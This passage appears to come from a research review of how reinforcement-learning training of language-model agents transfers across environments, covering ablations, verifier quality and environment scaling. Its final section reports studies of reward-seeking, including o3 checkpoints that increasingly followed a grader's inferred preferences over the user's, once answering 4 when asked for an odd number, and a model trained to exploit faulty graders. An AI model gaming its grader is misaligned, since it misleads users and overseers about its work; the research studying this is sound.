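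Four environments are too few to establish a link between either property and transfer. The rank correlation with transfer, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.4 for observation length and 0.6 for steps. A random ordering of four items would reach at least 0.4 38% of the time and at least 0.6 21% of the time. The number of steps also reflects failure more than planning, since ranking the environments by steps reverses their ranking by V2's success rate.

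The size of the gain in the training environment might also explain the losses elsewhere. The gain was smallest in SciWorld (20 points) and largest in ALFWorld (61), and ranking the environments by gain matches their ranking by loss better than ranking them by either property does. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 points to 4.7, still less than after ALFWorld training. The size of the gain therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but this does not show that the two chosen properties are the right ones.

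### Adding irrelevant text to observations

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of observation length directly, since it is easy to change without changing the task. They added text irrelevant to the goal in half of the training rollouts. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The actions, rules and rewards stayed the same. Liu and colleagues recommend adding more text until success in the training environment drops noticeably.

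The table gives success rates in per cent outside the training environment, first without the added text and then with it. V1 is the checkpoint without the SFT warm-up.

| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
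| V2 | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

Success rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 2.8 points. In the training environments, success changed by at most 4 points in either direction. The relative gains the paper reports for V1 are larger than these rates imply. In 14 of the 15 cases, the agent still did worse than its starting checkpoint, so the added text mostly makes the drop in success after training smaller. The exception is the V2 agent trained in WebShop, which reached 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 21.9% before training.

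The experiment supports the claim that practice in ignoring irrelevant text helps, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion. They regard the result as causal evidence that richer observations improve transfer, but the added text is useless by design, whereas a long Sokoban observation consists of positions the agent needs. Such practice might also help agents like Lv and colleagues', which lost 30 points when chatter surrounded the request. Another problem is that an agent that reads shopping pages while training in ALFWorld, as in the example with the monitor, has already seen text from WebShop, so WebShop is no longer an entirely unseen environment.

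### Reasoning before each action

Liu and colleagues also trained agents to output a command without first writing out any reasoning. These are the results for V2, first with reasoning and then without. The third column gives the gain in the training environment in percentage points, and the others give success rates elsewhere in per cent. A dash means there is no comparison.

| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
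|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60.6 → 51.3 | – | 30.5 → 1.0 | 9.8 → 6.5 | – |
| WebShop | 28.7 → 14.5 | 17.0 → 4.5 | – | 9.0 → 12.5 | 13.8 → 11.0 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 → 60.7 | 20.0 → 9.2 | 34.0 → 25.8 | – | 13.0 → 7.8 |
| SciWorld | 20.2 → 17.5 | 19.8 → 6.2 | 35.8 → 32.5 | 12.0 → 14.0 | – |

Across both starting checkpoints, success outside the training environment was lower without reasoning in 13 of 17 comparisons, while results in the training environments were mixed. Success in training can therefore mislead, most clearly for the agent trained in Sokoban. Without reasoning, it gained 25 points more in Sokoban but did worse in all three other environments. Starting from the V1 checkpoint, the agent trained in ALFWorld also gained slightly more there without reasoning, but its success in WebShop fell from 15.2% to 0.8%.

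Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent trained without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. This may be right, but they also turned reasoning off in the test. A model may do worse in WebShop when it cannot reason before acting, whatever it learned in ALFWorld. Testing the starting checkpoints without reasoning would show how much of the loss this explains. The paper's summary also lists relative falls of more than 200%, which are impossible for a success rate, so only the absolute rates are usable.

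### More environments or better verifiers

Building more environments leaves less of the budget for checking each one carefully. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper without new experiments, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for more environments. They say that adding tasks to one environment teaches an agent to reach more goals under the same rules, but that the agent can practise working out new rules only if the rules change during training. They count two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart from its actions and observations.

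Their formal argument compares V(E₀), the agent's expected reward in its training environment after some time to adapt, with V(E), the same measure in another environment. The mismatch is the average of |V(E) − V(E₀)| over the other environments. If an agent scores 0.9 in its training environment and 0.5 and 0.1 in two others, the mismatch is 0.6. Adding tasks to E₀ can raise the 0.9 without affecting the other scores. The argument shows that training in one environment does not optimise for the rest, but it does not establish how many environments would close the gap.

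Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that the bottleneck is the quality of existing environments and their reward signals. They agree that careful human design is often the fastest way to get good environments, and that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules. For such an agent, they suggest training on small variations of the environment it will be used in. They therefore argue for environment scaling only for agents that must adapt to new rules.

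Evidence that better verifiers help comes from the coding and terminal experiments. Stronger tests improved held-out success on the same coding tasks. Yao and colleagues' agents gained more from a filtered subset, less than 30% of a collection, than other agents had gained from the whole collection.

These results don't contradict the benefit of variety, because the studies used collections of different sizes. The collections used by He and colleagues contain at most a few hundred environments, all of which passed automatic checks, and most of the measured benefit from new repositories came from the first four. Yao and colleagues started from more than 11,000 terminal environments, most of them flawed. Removing most of such a collection may reduce variety only slightly, and it eliminates many false rewards. The terminal environments also share one command-line interface, so He and colleagues'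 definitions may class many of them as tasks rather than separate environments.

Quality also limits how far a developer can cheaply expand a collection of environments. He and colleagues replaced real environments with generated ones, keeping the total constant, and found that a moderate share of generated environments helped. Once these outnumbered real ones by about 8.5 to 1, success was lower than with only real environments. Zeng and colleagues tried to have language models build their environments, but found it hard to get reliable verifiers and clear problems without human work.

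No experiment has yet varied both the number of environments and the strength of their verifiers. A direct test would train four copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one for each combination of few or many environments and weak or strong verifiers. If weak verifiers cancelled the benefit of variety, the copy trained on many weakly checked environments would do no better on unseen environments than the copy trained on a few weakly checked ones. The order of the environments probably matters less, since Xi and colleagues got comparable results from training in sequence and on a mixture.

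### What varied training may favour

An agent can succeed in many unseen environments without having learned what its developers intended. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position helped because running to the right no longer always earned the reward. But variety cannot remove a strategy that earns reward in every training environment. Because all of these environments have a verifier, an agent could learn to work out what the verifier rewards and do that, which is known as reward-seeking.

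*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out rare, provided training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability means that variety must increase by roughly the same factor.

Arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful rollouts. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 10. A habit that works in every environment can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in both cases.

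The argument also applies to habits that developers want, such as reading the instructions carefully, because these help almost everywhere too. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over them only where the verifier rewards something other than the intended result, which is another reason to improve verifiers while adding environments.

Arguments about which traits training favours are still mostly qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for quantifying how training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

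A trait can also spread without causing success, like the pointless detour that GRPO reinforces in a successful purchase. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, model this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads if individuals that have it tend to leave more offspring. Here the individuals are rollouts, and reward determines which of them "reproduce". In models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in traits.

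Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found signs of reward-seeking in a much larger model than those in most of the experiments on agents. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. According to the first copy's documents, the grader, which scores the model's work, rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

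grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. The two preferences must conflict, because if the documents described only the grader's, the model might adopt it by inferring that users shared it.

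Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. In tests where other authorities conflicted, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, for example when it could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

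To check the method, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results show a drift during one training run, but they don't test the hypothesis about variety, because the number of environments was not what distinguished the checkpoints. The drift may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

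Ordinary held-out tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because unseen environments also have verifiers. An agent that is good at guessing what those verifiers reward would show a small generalisation gap and a large transfer gain. To test the hypothesis about variety, researchers could train copies of one model on 1, 16 and 256 environments, using the same amount of computation for each copy, and measure each copy's grader gap.
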